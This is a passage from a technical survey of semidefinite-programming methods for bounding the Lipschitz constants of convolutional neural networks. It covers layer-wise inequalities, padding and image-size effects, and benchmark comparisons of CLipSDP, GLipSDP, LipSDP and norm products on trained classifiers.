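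For a convolution followed by an activation, let $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ be the matrices of a Roesser realization and let $P$ be the block-diagonal matrix with blocks $P_1$ and $P_2$. The layer satisfies $V_{k-1}\ge V_k$ if there are such a $P\succeq0$ and a diagonal $\Lambda\succeq0$ with

$$\begin{pmatrix}P-A^\top PA&-A^\top PB&-C^\top\Lambda\\-B^\top PA&X_{k-1}-B^\top PB&-D^\top\Lambda\\-\Lambda C&-\Lambda D&2\Lambda-X_k\end{pmatrix}\succeq0 .$$

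The three block rows correspond to the state, the input and the activation's output. Multiplying the matrix on both sides by a vector of differences gives the energy balance again, where $X_{k-1}$ weights the input and $X_k$ the output. For a $3\times3$ kernel with 64 input and 64 output channels, the matrix has 384 rows, 64 more than in the inequality for the convolution alone.

In a one-dimensional example, the first layer computes $u(i)-u(i-1)$ and its negative in two channels, ReLU acts on each channel, and the second layer adds the results. The output is $|u(i)-u(i-1)|$, a simple edge detector. As the signal gets longer, the first layer's norm approaches $2\sqrt2$. The second layer's norm is $\sqrt2$, so the product of the norms approaches 4.

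For GLipSDP, the second layer allows $X_1$ to be the $2\times2$ matrix of ones. With the previous pixel as the state and $\Lambda=I$, the inequality for the first layer is

$$\begin{pmatrix}P&0&1&-1\\0&\rho-P&-1&1\\1&-1&1&-1\\-1&1&-1&1\end{pmatrix}\succeq0 .$$

Eliminating the last two rows and columns by a Schur complement leaves

$$\begin{pmatrix}P-1&1\\1&\rho-P-1\end{pmatrix}\succeq0 ,$$

which is the condition for the linear filter $[1,-1]$ on its own. Its optimum is $\rho=4$ at $P=2$, so the bound is 2. That is the correct limit. The absolute value only changes the signs of the filter's outputs, and near any signal without two equal neighbours, the network stretches small changes exactly as much as the filter does.

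### Pooling, sorting and residual layers

Other layers have simpler conditions. The constant $\mu$ in the table is the Lipschitz constant of the pooling layer.

| Layer | Form of $X_{k-1}$ and $X_k$ | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, no activation | any | $X_{k-1}\succeq W^\top X_kW$ |
| Average pooling | any | $X_{k-1}\succeq\mu^2X_k$ |
| Maximum pooling | diagonal | $X_{k-1}\succeq\mu^2X_k$ |
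| GroupSort | $\lambda I+\kappa\,\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$ for each group, $\lambda\ge0$ | $X_{k-1}\succeq X_k\succeq0$ |

Each $X_k$ lies between two layers and must have a form that suits both. For example, maximum pooling needs a diagonal $X_k$, so a convolution that comes just before it must work with a diagonal $X_k$ too.

Average pooling over non-overlapping windows of $\ell$ pixels has $\mu=1/\sqrt\ell$. The rule can be loose, because $V_k$ adds up the pixels separately and has no term for neighbours that cancel each other. For example, if the filter $[1,-1]$ feeds directly into an average over non-overlapping pairs, the filter's bound is 2 and $\mu=1/\sqrt2$, so GLipSDP gives about 1.41. The true constant approaches 1, because the average of two successive differences is half the difference between two pixels two places apart. Merging the two linear steps into one strided convolution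 recovers that value.

Maximum pooling needs a diagonal $X_k$ because different channels can take their maxima from different pixels. Suppose a window has two pixels and two channels, and both channels change by 1 at the first pixel and by 0 at the second. The difference between the channels then stays the same at each pixel. But if the first channel has its maximum at the first pixel and the second channel at the second, the outputs change by 1 and 0, so their difference changes. If $X_k$ weighs only this difference, the weighted change is zero before pooling and positive after it. Average pooling uses the same weights for every channel, so it doesn't have this problem.

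GroupSort divides the channels at each pixel into groups and sorts the values within each group. Researchers use it in networks with a prescribed Lipschitz constant because it preserves the length of gradients. Each output depends on the whole group rather than a single number, so the slope inequality doesn't apply. But sorting can't increase the distance between two vectors, and it leaves the sum of each group unchanged. The form in the table therefore has one weight for the squared distance and another, of either sign, for the squared change in the sum.

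A residual layer adds its input to its output, as in $y=u+W_2\,\sigma(W_1u+b_1)+b_2$. A simple bound for it is 1 plus the bound for the second branch. GLipSDP keeps the two branches together in the condition

$$\begin{pmatrix}X_{k-1}-X_k&-W_1^\top\Lambda-X_kW_2\\-\Lambda W_1-W_2^\top X_k&2\Lambda-W_2^\top X_kW_2\end{pmatrix}\succeq0 .$$

This helps when the branches partly cancel. The layer $y=u-\mathrm{ReLU}(u)$ returns $u$ for negative inputs and 0 for positive ones, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Adding the branches' constants gives a bound of 2. With $W_1=1$, $W_2=-1$, $X_k=1$ and $\Lambda=1$, the off-diagonal entries vanish and the condition becomes $X_{k-1}\ge1$, which gives the exact constant of 1.

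### What splitting costs

Pauli and colleagues prove that, for fully connected networks, splitting LipSDP's large inequality into a chain of small layer-wise ones loses no accuracy, because both formulations have the same optimal $\rho$.

One direction is simple. In the matrix for two hidden layers, divide the middle block $2\Lambda_1$ into $2\Lambda_1-X_1$ and $X_1$. The first part completes a small matrix for layer 1, and the second part completes a small matrix for the layers after it:

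$$\begin{pmatrix}\rho I&-W_1^\top\Lambda_1\\-\Lambda_1W_1&2\Lambda_1-X_1\end{pmatrix},\qquad\begin{pmatrix}X_1&-W_2^\top\Lambda_2\\-\Lambda_2W_2&2\Lambda_2-W_3^\top W_3\end{pmatrix}.$$

Adding the two matrices so that their copies of the shared block overlap gives the LipSDP matrix, which is positive semidefinite if both of them are.

Conversely, by the theorem, a suitable $X_1$ exists whenever the large matrix is positive semidefinite. The proof uses Schur complements to eliminate one layer at a time, starting from the output end. Eliminating the last block subtracts a matrix from $2\Lambda_1$, and the subtracted matrix can serve as $X_1$. The same step then applies to the next layer.

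Xue and colleagues had obtained an equivalent result in 2022 from the pattern of zeros in the LipSDP matrix. In this pattern, called chordal, nonzero entries occur only in overlapping blocks along the diagonal, and a general theorem allows such a matrix to be split without loss. They tested the split version on 50 random networks with 5 to 50 layers, and it was much faster than LipSDP on those with more than about 20.

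The theorem of Pauli and colleagues covers only fully connected networks. For convolutional networks, they state that a similar argument relates GLipSDP to CLipSDP, and the two methods gave the same bounds in their tests.

Splitting makes each matrix smaller but adds unknowns. For 32 linear layers of width 64 with activations between them, the single LipSDP matrix has 2,048 rows, while each small matrix has at most 128. LipSDP has 1,984 multipliers to find. The split version has the same multipliers plus 31 symmetric matrices $X_k$ with 2,080 unknowns each, which adds 64,480 unknowns.

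On random fully connected networks, Pauli and colleagues found that LipSDP was faster up to about eight layers and GLipSDP was faster beyond that. Grouping several layers into one inequality, with an $X_k$ only between groups, leaves the bound unchanged. For 32 layers of 32 neurons, the fastest arrangement was eight groups of four layers. With 64 neurons per layer, each $X_k$ has about four times as many unknowns, and the fastest arrangement was four groups of eight layers.

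## Whether the bound is independent of image size

Calling a Lipschitz bound independent of image size can mean that it holds for images of every size, that it takes the same time to compute at every size, or that the network's true Lipschitz constant is the same at every size. For the convolutional part of a network, the bounds from CLipSDP and GLipSDP hold for every image size and take the same time to compute at each. The network's true constant usually changes with image size.

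GLipSDP bounds the Lipschitz constant of the one-dimensional edge detector $|u(i)-u(i-1)|$ by 2 at every image size. With full padding, this bound is about 8% above the true constant for three pixels and less than 0.2% above it for 28. The true constant stays the same as image size changes only in special cases, such as networks with only one-pixel kernels.

### Zero padding and cropping

Gramlich and colleagues place each image on an unbounded grid that is zero outside the image's frame, so the difference between two images of the same size is also zero there. Biases can make hidden values outside the frame nonzero, but where neither image affects these values, they are the same for both images and cancel in the difference.

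Real networks rarely keep the whole grid. With "same" padding, each layer crops its output to the original image size, and the next layer pads it with zeros again. Pauli and colleagues' GLipSDP paper shows that this cropping can't invalidate the bound. GLipSDP's weighted difference between two runs, $V_k$, is a sum with one nonnegative term per pixel. Cropping removes some of these terms, so it cannot increase $V_k$. The chain $V_0\ge V_1\ge\dots\ge V_l$ therefore still holds for images of any height and width.

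CLipSDP puts all layers into one inequality and has no separate $V_k$ to crop, so it needs a different argument. If the network crops a hidden value, that value is zero in both runs, so the difference $\Delta w$ at that pixel is zero whatever $\Delta z$ is. The slope inequality $\Delta w(\Delta z-\Delta w)\ge0$ then holds with equality, as if the activation had slope zero there. CLipSDP's bound holds for every slope between 0 and 1, so it also holds with cropping.

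Cropping can nevertheless raise the true constant of a network. Consider a one-dimensional network with two hidden channels,

$$h_1(i)=\mathrm{ReLU}(u(i)),\qquad h_2(i)=\mathrm{ReLU}(u(i-1)+b),\qquad y(i)=h_1(i)-h_2(i+1).$$

The second channel moves the image one pixel to the right, and the last layer moves it back. With $b=0$ and no cropping, the two channels cancel, so the output is always zero and the Lipschitz constant is 0. With "same" padding, the network discards the value of $h_2$ that lands just beyond the right edge. The ReLU of the last pixel is then not cancelled and becomes the last output, so the constant is 1 at every image size. The semidefinite bounds for this network are at least 1, so they remain valid. But the constant on an uncropped grid is not always an upper bound for the cropped network.

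### Circular and reflection padding

In *LipKernel*, Pauli and colleagues note that their layer-wise inequalities cover every kind of zero padding, whereas two earlier methods that construct layers in the Fourier domain work only with circular padding. The layer-wise inequalities also cover circular padding. If the image is repeated periodically over the whole grid, the state repeats with the same period, because the state at a pixel depends only on a few nearby pixels. When we sum the energy balance over one copy of the image, the energy leaving at the bottom equals the energy entering at the top, and the energy leaving at the right equals the energy entering at the left. The storage terms therefore cancel, which leaves $\|y\|\le\gamma\|u\|$.

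The argument extends to whole networks with circular padding because activations act on each pixel separately. For a single layer, it agrees with the frequency formula that Delattre and colleagues use for the circular norm.

Reflection padding is different because it surrounds the image with mirrored copies of pixels near the edge, so a change in one of those pixels enters the layer more than once. For example, the filter that adds the left and right neighbours of each pixel has norm 2 on the unbounded grid. With reflection, the neighbour beyond the left edge is a copy of the second pixel. On any image at least four pixels wide, changing the second pixel by 1 changes the first output by 2 and the third by 1. The output change has length $\sqrt5\approx2.24$, which is more than the unbounded-grid norm of 2.

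A valid bound must therefore include the norm of the padding step. Suppose the padding is $p$ pixels wide, the mirror image leaves out the edge pixel, and the image is at least $2p+2$ pixels wide. In one dimension, no pixel then appears more than twice, and the norm of the padding is $\sqrt2$. In two dimensions, pixels near a corner appear four times, and the norm is 2. Multiplying the bound by 2 for every layer with reflection padding keeps it valid, but in a ten-layer network this raises the bound by a factor of 1,024, even though only pixels near the border appear more than once.

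### Dense heads

Fully connected layers after flattening make the problem depend on image size again. Their weights fit only one image size, so the network has no Lipschitz constant at other sizes unless someone trains new fully connected layers.

The matrix inequality for the head also grows with the image. Its upper left block contains one copy of the channel matrix $X$ for each pixel in the convolutional part's output. In the digit classifier of Gramlich and colleagues, the convolutions reduce a $28\times28$ image to $16\times16$ pixels with five channels, so the block has 1,280 rows. For a $56\times56$ image, the same kernels would leave $44\times44$ pixels and 9,680 rows. $X$ has only 15 unknowns in either case, but the solver still has to keep the larger matrix positive semidefinite. In their handwritten-digit test, the solver took about 19 times as long for $28\times28$ images as for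 $14\times14$ ones.

Even the best possible bound can grow with the image. Suppose a network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(u(i)-u(i-1))$ at each of $n$ pixels with "same" padding, and its head sums the results to give the total of all rises along the signal. On a sawtooth that ends on a peak, raising any peak slightly raises the output by the same amount, and raising any valley slightly lowers it by the same amount. All $n$ partial derivatives are therefore $\pm1$, and the gradient has length $\sqrt n$. No signal gives a longer gradient, because each derivative is a difference of two slopes in $[0,1]$. The true constant is therefore $\sqrt n$, so no finite bound holds for all image sizes.

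GLipSDP gives a bound of $2\sqrt n$ for this network. The filter contributes the factor of 2, and the head contributes $\sqrt n$ because it requires $X\ge n$, the squared norm of a row of $n$ ones. The general condition for flattening in the GLipSDP paper would allow a different matrix for every pair of pixels, but the convolutional layer before it requires the same matrix at every pixel and no terms between pixels. $X$ has to be this large because of signals whose changes all have the same sign, while the filter reaches its gain of 2 on signals whose changes alternate in sign. The bound multiplies the two worst-case gains, although no signal can reach both.

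### Global averaging and changes per pixel

Many classifiers avoid the flattened vector by averaging each channel over all positions, so the fully connected layer that follows can have a fixed size and the network accepts images of any size. Its Lipschitz constant tends to fall as the image grows. An average over $N\times N$ positions has constant $1/N$, by the rule for average pooling that Pauli and colleagues prove in their paper on one-dimensional networks. If the bound for the convolutional part is 8 and the final layer has norm 3, the bound for the classifier is $24/N$, which is 3.4 for $N=7$ and 1.7 for $N=14$.

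The bound is 24 at $N=1$, so a single number that holds for every image size would have to be at least 24. It is more useful to state the bound as a function of $N$. By contrast, taking the maximum over all positions has Lipschitz constant 1 at every size, and summing over all positions has constant $N$.

Image size also affects how to interpret the result. If every value in an $N\times N$ image with $c$ channels changes by $\varepsilon$, the change has Euclidean length $\varepsilon N\sqrt c$. A fixed Euclidean radius therefore allows a smaller uniform change on a larger image. On a grey image 28 pixels wide, the radius of 0.14 from the earlier margin example allows every pixel to change by 0.005, a little more than one of the 255 steps in brightness. On a colour image 224 pixels wide, it allows every value to change by less than a tenth of a step.

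With global averaging the two effects can cancel. If the convolutional part keeps the image at $N\times N$ positions and has bound $\gamma$, a change of $\varepsilon$ in every input value moves the averages by at most

$$\frac1N\cdot\gamma\cdot\varepsilon N\sqrt c=\gamma\,\varepsilon\sqrt c ,$$

which doesn't depend on $N$.

### One hundred random kernels

Gramlich and colleagues also used their 100 random $3\times3$ kernels to test how accuracy depends on image size. They drew each kernel entry from a standard normal distribution and ran five methods on images up to about 50 pixels wide.

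| Method | Bound as the image grows | Computing time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roesser model with few states | constant | constant | somewhat loose |
| Roesser model that stores all needed pixels | constant | constant | appeared exact for unbounded images |
| Fornasini–Marchesini model | constant | constant | looser than the Roesser models |
| LipSDP on the unrolled matrix | changes | about $d^{11}$ for width $d$ | exact for that width |
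| Norm of the unrolled matrix | changes | about $d^8$ | exact for that width |

The Fornasini–Marchesini model is another state-space form of a two-dimensional system. It can describe the same filters as the Roesser model, but each pixel has a single state, computed from the states of neighbouring pixels.

LipSDP was exact because a single linear layer has no activation function to approximate. For a fixed width, LipSDP and the norm of the unrolled matrix gave lower values than the two-dimensional methods, whose bounds must also hold for larger images. The unrolled norm for one width is only a lower bound on the constant for all widths.

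The exponents 11 and 8 are empirical estimates for these implementations. A full singular value decomposition of a matrix with $d^2$ rows and columns takes on the order of $d^6$ operations, so the measured $d^8$ probably includes other costs. Gramlich and colleagues call a single layer an extreme and artificial test that favours their approach, but it isolates the effect of the state-space model because there are no activations or dense head to add error.

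### Errors at the border

In the GLipSDP paper, Pauli and colleagues list the approximations that can make their bound too large. They describe activations by quadratic inequalities, use quadratic functions $V_k$, restrict the form of the matrices $X_k$ and treat finite images as signals on an unbounded grid. They regard the last as a special case of restricting $X_k$, since matrices that varied from pixel to pixel could account for the image border. Unrolling the convolutions removes the errors from restricting $X_k$ and from the unbounded grid, but it requires much more computation.

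The border matters most when the kernel is large compared with the image. A $3\times3$ kernel of ones with full padding has norm 3 on a single pixel, 5 on a $2\times2$ image and 6.37 on a $3\times3$ image, and the norm approaches 9 as the image grows. Gramlich and colleagues suspected that this effect contributed to their looser result on digit images 14 pixels wide, where the first kernel was $9\times9$.

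CLipSDP and GLipSDP also use the same activation multipliers $\Lambda$ at every pixel, whereas LipSDP can choose them separately. With circular padding and stride 1, separate multipliers do not improve the bound. If a set of multipliers satisfies LipSDP's inequality, the same set shifted by one pixel also satisfies it, because the network applies the same operations at every position. The inequality is linear in the multipliers and in $\rho$, the squared bound. Averaging over all shifts therefore gives multipliers that are the same at every pixel and satisfy the inequality with the same $\rho$.

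With zero padding, separate multipliers can help because pixels near the border have fewer neighbours. This fits the one-dimensional experiment by Pauli and colleagues, in which LipSDP had its clearest advantage on short signals.

### Missing terms between pixels

GLipSDP gives a looser bound because its functions $V_k$ can't represent how a change at one pixel is tied to a change at the next. This restriction remains even when there is no border.

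The two-channel network from above shows the effect if we set $b=-1$. Without cropping, it computes

$$y(i)=\mathrm{ReLU}(u(i))-\mathrm{ReLU}(u(i)-1),$$

which clips each pixel to the range from 0 to 1. Its true constant is 1 at every size. If both channels read the same pixel directly, without the shift, GLipSDP would give 1 as well, but the shift raises its bound to 2.

To see why, let $X_1$ have diagonal entries $p$ and $r$ and off-diagonal entry $q$. On a long hidden signal that alternates between $+1$ and $-1$ in both channels at once, the last layer subtracts neighbours of opposite sign and produces outputs of $\pm2$. The condition $V_1\ge V_2$ then requires $p+2q+r\ge4$. If two long images are brighter than 1 everywhere and differ by the same amount at every pixel, both hidden channels change by that amount. Apart from effects at the ends, $V_1$ is then $p+2q+r$ times the input energy,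 so $\rho\ge4$ and the bound is at least 2. Both layers have norm $\sqrt2$, so the norm product is also 2, and GLipSDP does not improve on it here.

CLipSDP gives the exact value of 1. Let $a$ be the change in the previous input pixel, which the first layer stores, and let $c$ be the change in the previous value of $h_1$, which the last layer stores. The storage function

$$V(a,c)=(a-c)^2+c^2$$

satisfies the energy balance with $\rho=1$ and $\Lambda=I$. If $w_2$ is the current change in $h_2$, the two sides of the balance differ by the square $(a-c-w_2)^2$. The certificate depends on the cross term $-2ac$, which links the states of two different layers. CLipSDP allows such terms because it puts the states of all layers into one vector. GLipSDP has a separate storage matrix for each layer and excludes them.

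Splitting a network into layers can therefore make the bound less accurate when the layers are convolutions. GLipSDP and CLipSDP nevertheless gave equal bounds in the tests by Pauli and colleagues. Their paper's combined inequality for several convolutional layers also gives each layer its own storage matrix, so equal bounds would be expected if they used that form for CLipSDP.

### The choice of realization

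The exactness of the matrix inequality for a single linear layer in one dimension is a theorem of dissipativity theory, as Pauli and colleagues point out, and it holds for any given $X_{k-1}$ and $X_k$. All realizations of a one-dimensional filter therefore lead to the same bound. (Once activations come in, the bound can be loose even in one dimension.)

In two dimensions, the separate blocks $P_1$ and $P_2$ can make the bound too large, by an amount that depends on the realization. To see why, feed a wave into a layer with one input and one output channel. The storage terms cancel, and the positive semidefinite matrix in the inequality becomes a sum of squares:

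$$\gamma^2-|F(\omega_1,\omega_2)|^2=\sum_k|g_k(\omega_1,\omega_2)|^2 .$$

Each $g_k$ is the frequency response of a linear combination of the input and the state entries, so the solver can certify $\gamma$ only if it can write the left side using filters the state already computes.

For the kernel that takes differences along rows and columns, the two squares from the calculation by hand are enough. With $z_1=e^{-\mathrm i\omega_1}$ and $z_2=e^{-\mathrm i\omega_2}$, they give

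$$16-|1-z_1|^2\,|1-z_2|^2=|1+z_1|^2\,|1-z_2|^2+4\,|1+z_2|^2 ,$$

and the bound of 4 is exact. A general $3\times3$ kernel may need filters that a small state doesn't provide. The compact Roesser realization has two numbers in each state, so together with the input it offers combinations of five filters. The redundant realization in the experiment stores all eight earlier pixels under the kernel and offers combinations of nine. It stores four of those pixels in both states, and Gramlich and colleagues therefore restricted the inequality to states that can actually occur. The number of unknowns in $P_1$ and $P_2$ rises from 6 to 42.

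This helps to explain why the redundant model was more accurate, but it doesn't prove that the model is always exact. In two variables, some nonnegative trigonometric polynomials are not sums of squares of polynomials of half their degree. Gramlich and colleagues write only that the bounds "appear to be exact" and leave the question to further research. More generally, they observed that adding states improved the bounds, and they cite a similar result in control theory, where a sequence of larger and larger relaxations becomes exact in the limit for systems with one continuous and one discrete axis.

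The extra states greatly increase memory use in layers of ordinary size. With 64 input and 64 output channels, the redundant realization of a $3\times3$ kernel has 147,840 unknowns in its storage matrices, compared with 16,512 for the compact one. The dense matrix that a standard interior-point solver builds would take about 175 gigabytes instead of 2.2.

Changing coordinates within $x_1$ or within $x_2$ doesn't affect the bound, because $P_1$ and $P_2$ can absorb the change. Starting the recursion from another corner of the image, or exchanging the roles of rows and columns, may change the bound. Neither adds states when the kernel is square and the numbers of input and output channels are equal. Since every realization gives a valid bound, one can try several and keep the smallest bound.

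## Comparison with norm products on trained networks

On most of the small trained convolutional networks tested, the norm product is 1.4 to 2.5 times as large as the bounds from CLipSDP and GLipSDP. The ratio is 29 for one convolutional network and 61 for a network without convolutions. The improvement depends heavily on how much of a network the solver can analyse at once, and even the improved bounds may be far above the true Lipschitz constant.

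### A digit classifier at two image sizes

Gramlich and colleagues tested CLipSDP on an MNIST digit classifier. The network has two convolutional layers with five channels each and kernels of $9\times9$ and $5\times5$, followed by a dense layer of 50 neurons and an output layer of 10, with ReLU between the layers. After 14 epochs of stochastic gradient descent, it misclassified 0.88% of the test digits. LipSDP ran out of memory on the full $28\times28$ images, so the researchers repeated the comparison on images downsampled to $14\times14$.

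| Image size | Method | Upper bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $14\times14$ | CLipSDP | 23.9 | 82.7 s |
| $14\times14$ | LipSDP | 12.0 | 334 s |
| $14\times14$ | Norm product | 43.0 | 0.01 s |
| $28\times28$ | CLipSDP | 18.9 | 1,550 s |
| $28\times28$ | LipSDP | out of memory | – |
| $28\times28$ | Norm product | 47.3 | 0.6 s |

For full-size images, the norm product is 2.5 times as large as CLipSDP's bound. By the margin formula, using CLipSDP's bound raises the guaranteed radius from 0.030 to 0.075 for an image that the network classifies with a margin of 2. Calculating CLipSDP's bound took 26 minutes, about 2,600 times as long as the norm product, but this only has to be done once per trained network because the bound applies to every image.

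CLipSDP's bound is lower for the larger images, while the norm product rises from 43.0 to 47.3. The dense layers fit only one image size, so the two rows describe networks with different weights and don't show the effect of image size on one network. If the smaller network uses the same kernels without padding, its first dense layer receives only $2\times2$ pixels with five channels, or 20 numbers, compared with 1,280 in the larger network. Isolating the effect of size would require keeping the kernels fixed and comparing only the convolutional part, for which CLipSDP gives the same bound at every size.

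For the smaller network, LipSDP's 12.0 is also a valid upper bound, so the true constant is at most about half of CLipSDP's 23.9. Border effects probably account for part of the excess. As an extreme example, a $9\times9$ kernel of ones without padding has norm 42.5 on a $14\times14$ image, and the norm approaches 81 as the image grows.

### Convolutional backbones

In the GLipSDP paper, Pauli and colleagues first bounded the Lipschitz constant of the convolutional part alone, which they call the backbone. They trained MNIST classifiers with 2, 4, 8 or 16 convolutional layers and 8, 16 or 32 channels, and applied both the semidefinite and norm-product methods to each backbone. Every backbone layer took a $14\times14$ image and returned one of the same size.

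GLipSDP and CLipSDP gave equal bounds, which were lower than the norm product. LipSDP could handle only the smallest backbone, which has two layers and eight channels. Its bound was lower than GLipSDP's but took more than 5,000 times as long to compute. When unrolled, the smallest backbone has 3,136 neurons and the largest has 100,352. GLipSDP needs only 16 activation multipliers for the smallest and 512 for the largest.

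CLipSDP was slightly slower than GLipSDP on the smallest backbone, but the difference grew with depth. On the 16-layer backbones with 8 and 16 channels, solving several small inequalities was faster than solving a single large one and gave the same bound.

These backbones have unusually small norms. Even with 16 layers, their norm products were around 15 or lower, an average layer norm of about 1.2. The ResNet18 layers listed earlier have norms between 2 and 16, and sixteen layers of norm 4 would have a norm product above four billion. The backbone tests therefore provide strong evidence about computing time but little evidence about how much GLipSDP improves the bound for deep networks with larger norms.

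### Cutting a network into pieces

For complete classifiers, even GLipSDP can run out of memory. One can then cut the network into pieces, bound each piece separately and multiply the results. *Scalable Lipschitz Estimation for CNNs* (2024) traces this approach to the LipSDP paper and justifies it with the composition rule that also gives the norm product. In the LipSDP paper, Fazlyab and colleagues cut a fully connected network with 100 hidden layers into pieces of six hidden layers each. Their largest test, on a network with 50,000 hidden neurons, took about 12 minutes with one multiplier per neuron and about 4 minutes with one per layer.

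Cutting a network makes the Lipschitz estimate less accurate because it restricts GLipSDP's matrix $X_k$ at the cut to a multiple of the identity. Cutting an ordinary network after every linear layer gives the norm product again.

### Seven classifiers

Pauli and colleagues compared complete and split versions of the semidefinite methods on seven classifiers. Five were for MNIST and two for CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-pixel-wide colour photographs in ten classes.

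- LeNet-5, a classic digit recognizer, has two $5\times5$ convolutions with 6 and 16 channels, each followed by pooling over $2\times2$ windows, and dense layers of 120, 84 and 10 neurons. The MNIST version used average pooling and the CIFAR-10 version used maximum pooling.
- The names 2C2F, 4C3F and 6C2F give the numbers of convolutional and fully connected layers. The first has a hidden dense layer of 100 neurons, and the other two have hidden dense layers of 512.
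- FC-R18 and C-R18 are residual networks with 18 layers, most of them in eight residual blocks. FC-R18 is fully connected with a width of 64, and C-R18 is convolutional with 16 channels.

The table gives each upper bound, with the computing time in seconds in brackets. A dash means that there was no result.

| Network | Test accuracy | GLipSDP | Split GLipSDP | Split LipSDP | Norm product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
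| LeNet-5, MNIST | 99.0% | 201.5 (126) | 237.8 (117) | 292.4 (17) | 423.7 |
| 2C2F, MNIST | 96.0% | 7.04 (909) | 10.46 (329) | 9.63 (7,344) | 16.06 |
| 4C3F, MNIST | 99.2% | – | 556,400 (2,659) | 13.2 million (638) | 16.2 million |
| FC-R18, MNIST | 97.4% | 7,265 (59) | 59,040 (4) | 127,800 (1) | 443,500 |
| C-R18, MNIST | 98.7% | 362 million (98) | 606 million (36) | 97.8 million (77,471) | 782 million |
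| LeNet-5, CIFAR-10 | 61.2% | 3,183 (152) | 3,501 (97) | 3,135 (22) | 4,876 |
| 6C2F, CIFAR-10 | 68.4% | – | 12.1 million (8,729) | – | 16.9 million |

The 2C2F network shows most clearly how much accuracy the two-dimensional representation loses. Both split methods divide this network between the convolutional part and the dense head, and LipSDP and GLipSDP are equivalent for fully connected layers. The difference between GLipSDP's bound of 10.46 and LipSDP's 9.63 therefore comes from the two convolutions, where GLipSDP's bound is 9% higher. LipSDP took 22 times as long.

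Without the cut, GLipSDP's bound falls to 7.04, 27% below the split LipSDP result. Analysing the convolutions and the dense head together tightened the bound more here than the two-dimensional representation loosened it.

This trade lowers the bound on one of the two LeNet-5 networks and raises it on the other. Split LipSDP cuts the network after every pooling layer, so it analyses each convolution separately, and its bound for each is never below that convolution's norm. Split GLipSDP analyses the two convolutions together. Both methods treat the three dense layers as one piece, so any difference between their bounds must again come from the convolutional part. Split GLipSDP's bound is 19% lower on MNIST but 12% higher on CIFAR-10. For the CIFAR-10 network, multiplying the norms of the two convolutions at the true image size would therefore have been more accurate than GLipSDP's joint analysis.

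Pauli and colleagues suspect that the two-dimensional representation and the quadratic treatment of maximum pooling both contribute to the poor result on CIFAR-10. Maximum pooling requires a diagonal $X_k$, unlike the average pooling in the MNIST version. The complete GLipSDP bound on CIFAR-10 is within 2% of the split LipSDP bound, so analyzing the convolutions and dense head jointly recovers most of the lost tightness.

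For C-R18, split LipSDP's bound is 3.7 times lower than GLipSDP's, but took 21.5 hours to compute instead of 98 seconds. The gap between the bounds is probably due to the small image in the residual blocks. The first convolution and the pooling layer each halve the width, which leaves about 7 pixels. On an image of that width, a $3\times3$ kernel of ones with "same" padding has norm 8.11, while its size-independent norm is 9. An 11% excess in each of the 16 convolutions in the residual blocks would compound to a factor of about 5. Trained kernels differ from this example, but it shows that border effects alone could produce a gap of this size.

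### The two largest improvements

Split GLipSDP's bound for 4C3F is 29 times lower than the norm product. The method analysed the four convolutions together but cut the dense head into single layers, so nearly all of this improvement must come from the convolutional part. Split LipSDP had to cut between all the convolutions to avoid running out of memory, and its bound is only 1.2 times lower than the norm product.

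A factor of 29 is large for four layers but possible. Scaman and Virmaux estimate that, for layers with unrelated leading singular directions, each activation can reduce the bound by a factor of about $\pi$, so the three activations between the four convolutions could reduce it by $\pi^3\approx31$. For the 6C2F network, split GLipSDP analysed the first three convolutions together and the next two together. These pieces also contain three activations in total, but the bound is only 1.4 times lower than the norm product. The 4C3F result comes from one trained network, and nothing else in the table suggests that the bound usually improves so much for convolutional networks of this depth.

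FC-R18 has the largest improvement, a factor of 61, although it has no convolutions. Part of this gain comes from analysing more of the network jointly. Split LipSDP adds the bounds for the two branches of each residual block and gives a bound of 127,800. Split GLipSDP keeps both branches in one inequality, which lowers the bound to 59,040. Analysing all the blocks together lowers it by another factor of 8, to 7,265.

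C-R18 also has eight residual blocks, but complete GLipSDP improves on its norm product by a factor of only 2.2. The two networks differ in too many ways to attribute the smaller improvement to convolutions alone, but the comparison with split LipSDP shows that the two-dimensional representation accounts for part of it.

Complete GLipSDP ran out of memory on 4C3F and 6C2F, the two networks with dense layers of 512 neurons. A symmetric matrix $X_k$ of that width has 131,328 unknowns, for which a standard interior-point solver would need about 138 gigabytes. For the 120-neuron layer in LeNet-5, $X_k$ has only 7,260 unknowns and the solver would need about 0.4 gigabytes. Pauli and colleagues used an ordinary notebook computer, so more memory would help, but the requirement grows with the fourth power of the layer width.

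### AlexNet and the distance from measured values

A bound can be well below the norm product and still be loose, as the bounds from CLipSDP (23.9) and LipSDP (12.0) showed. Measurements at individual inputs indicate how loose a bound might still be.

*Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) compared upper bounds with the largest values measured on MNIST test images. For a fully connected network, the norm product was 2,042, a tighter upper bound was 801, and the largest measured value was 18.9. For a convolutional network, the norm product was 733, which is 326 times the largest measured value of 2.25.

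If a semidefinite method lowered this convolutional network's bound by a factor of 2.5, as in the full-size digit classifier, the bound would still be about 130 times the measured value. The test images give only a lower bound on the constant, so the paper's measurements don't establish its conclusion that the actual constant of a convolutional network is much lower than that of a fully connected network of similar size.

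Comparisons on larger networks go back at least to 2018, when Zou, Balan and Singh studied AlexNet and GoogleNet, two early classifiers for ImageNet photographs, in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*. They used frequency responses to bound only the convolutional part of each network. For each layer, they took the largest factor by which the filters can amplify a wave's energy, which is the square of the maximum frequency response. Their theory treats images as continuous signals of finite energy, so it avoids unrolled matrices, as the two-dimensional systems approach does.

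A linear program then combines the layers. Let $y_m$ be the energy that layer $m$ passes to the next layer, and $z_m$ the energy that it sends directly to the network's output. With one unit of input energy, the program maximizes the total output,

$$\max\;\sum_{m=1}^{M}z_m\quad\text{with}\quad y_0=1,\qquad y_m+z_m\le B_m\,y_{m-1},$$

where $B_m$ is the largest energy gain from the layer's input to both outputs together. Further constraints limit each output separately. The joint constraint matters for scattering networks, which use fixed wavelet filters and produce features at every layer. If each layer has $B_m=1$, it can only divide the energy between the features and the next layer, so the total output energy can never exceed the input energy. Bounding the features from each of the $M$ layers separately would allow a total of $M$.

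If a network produces an output only after its last layer, there is no energy to divide, and the program reduces to a product of layer gains. For a sequential classifier such as AlexNet, the program's value is therefore closer to a norm product than to a semidefinite bound.

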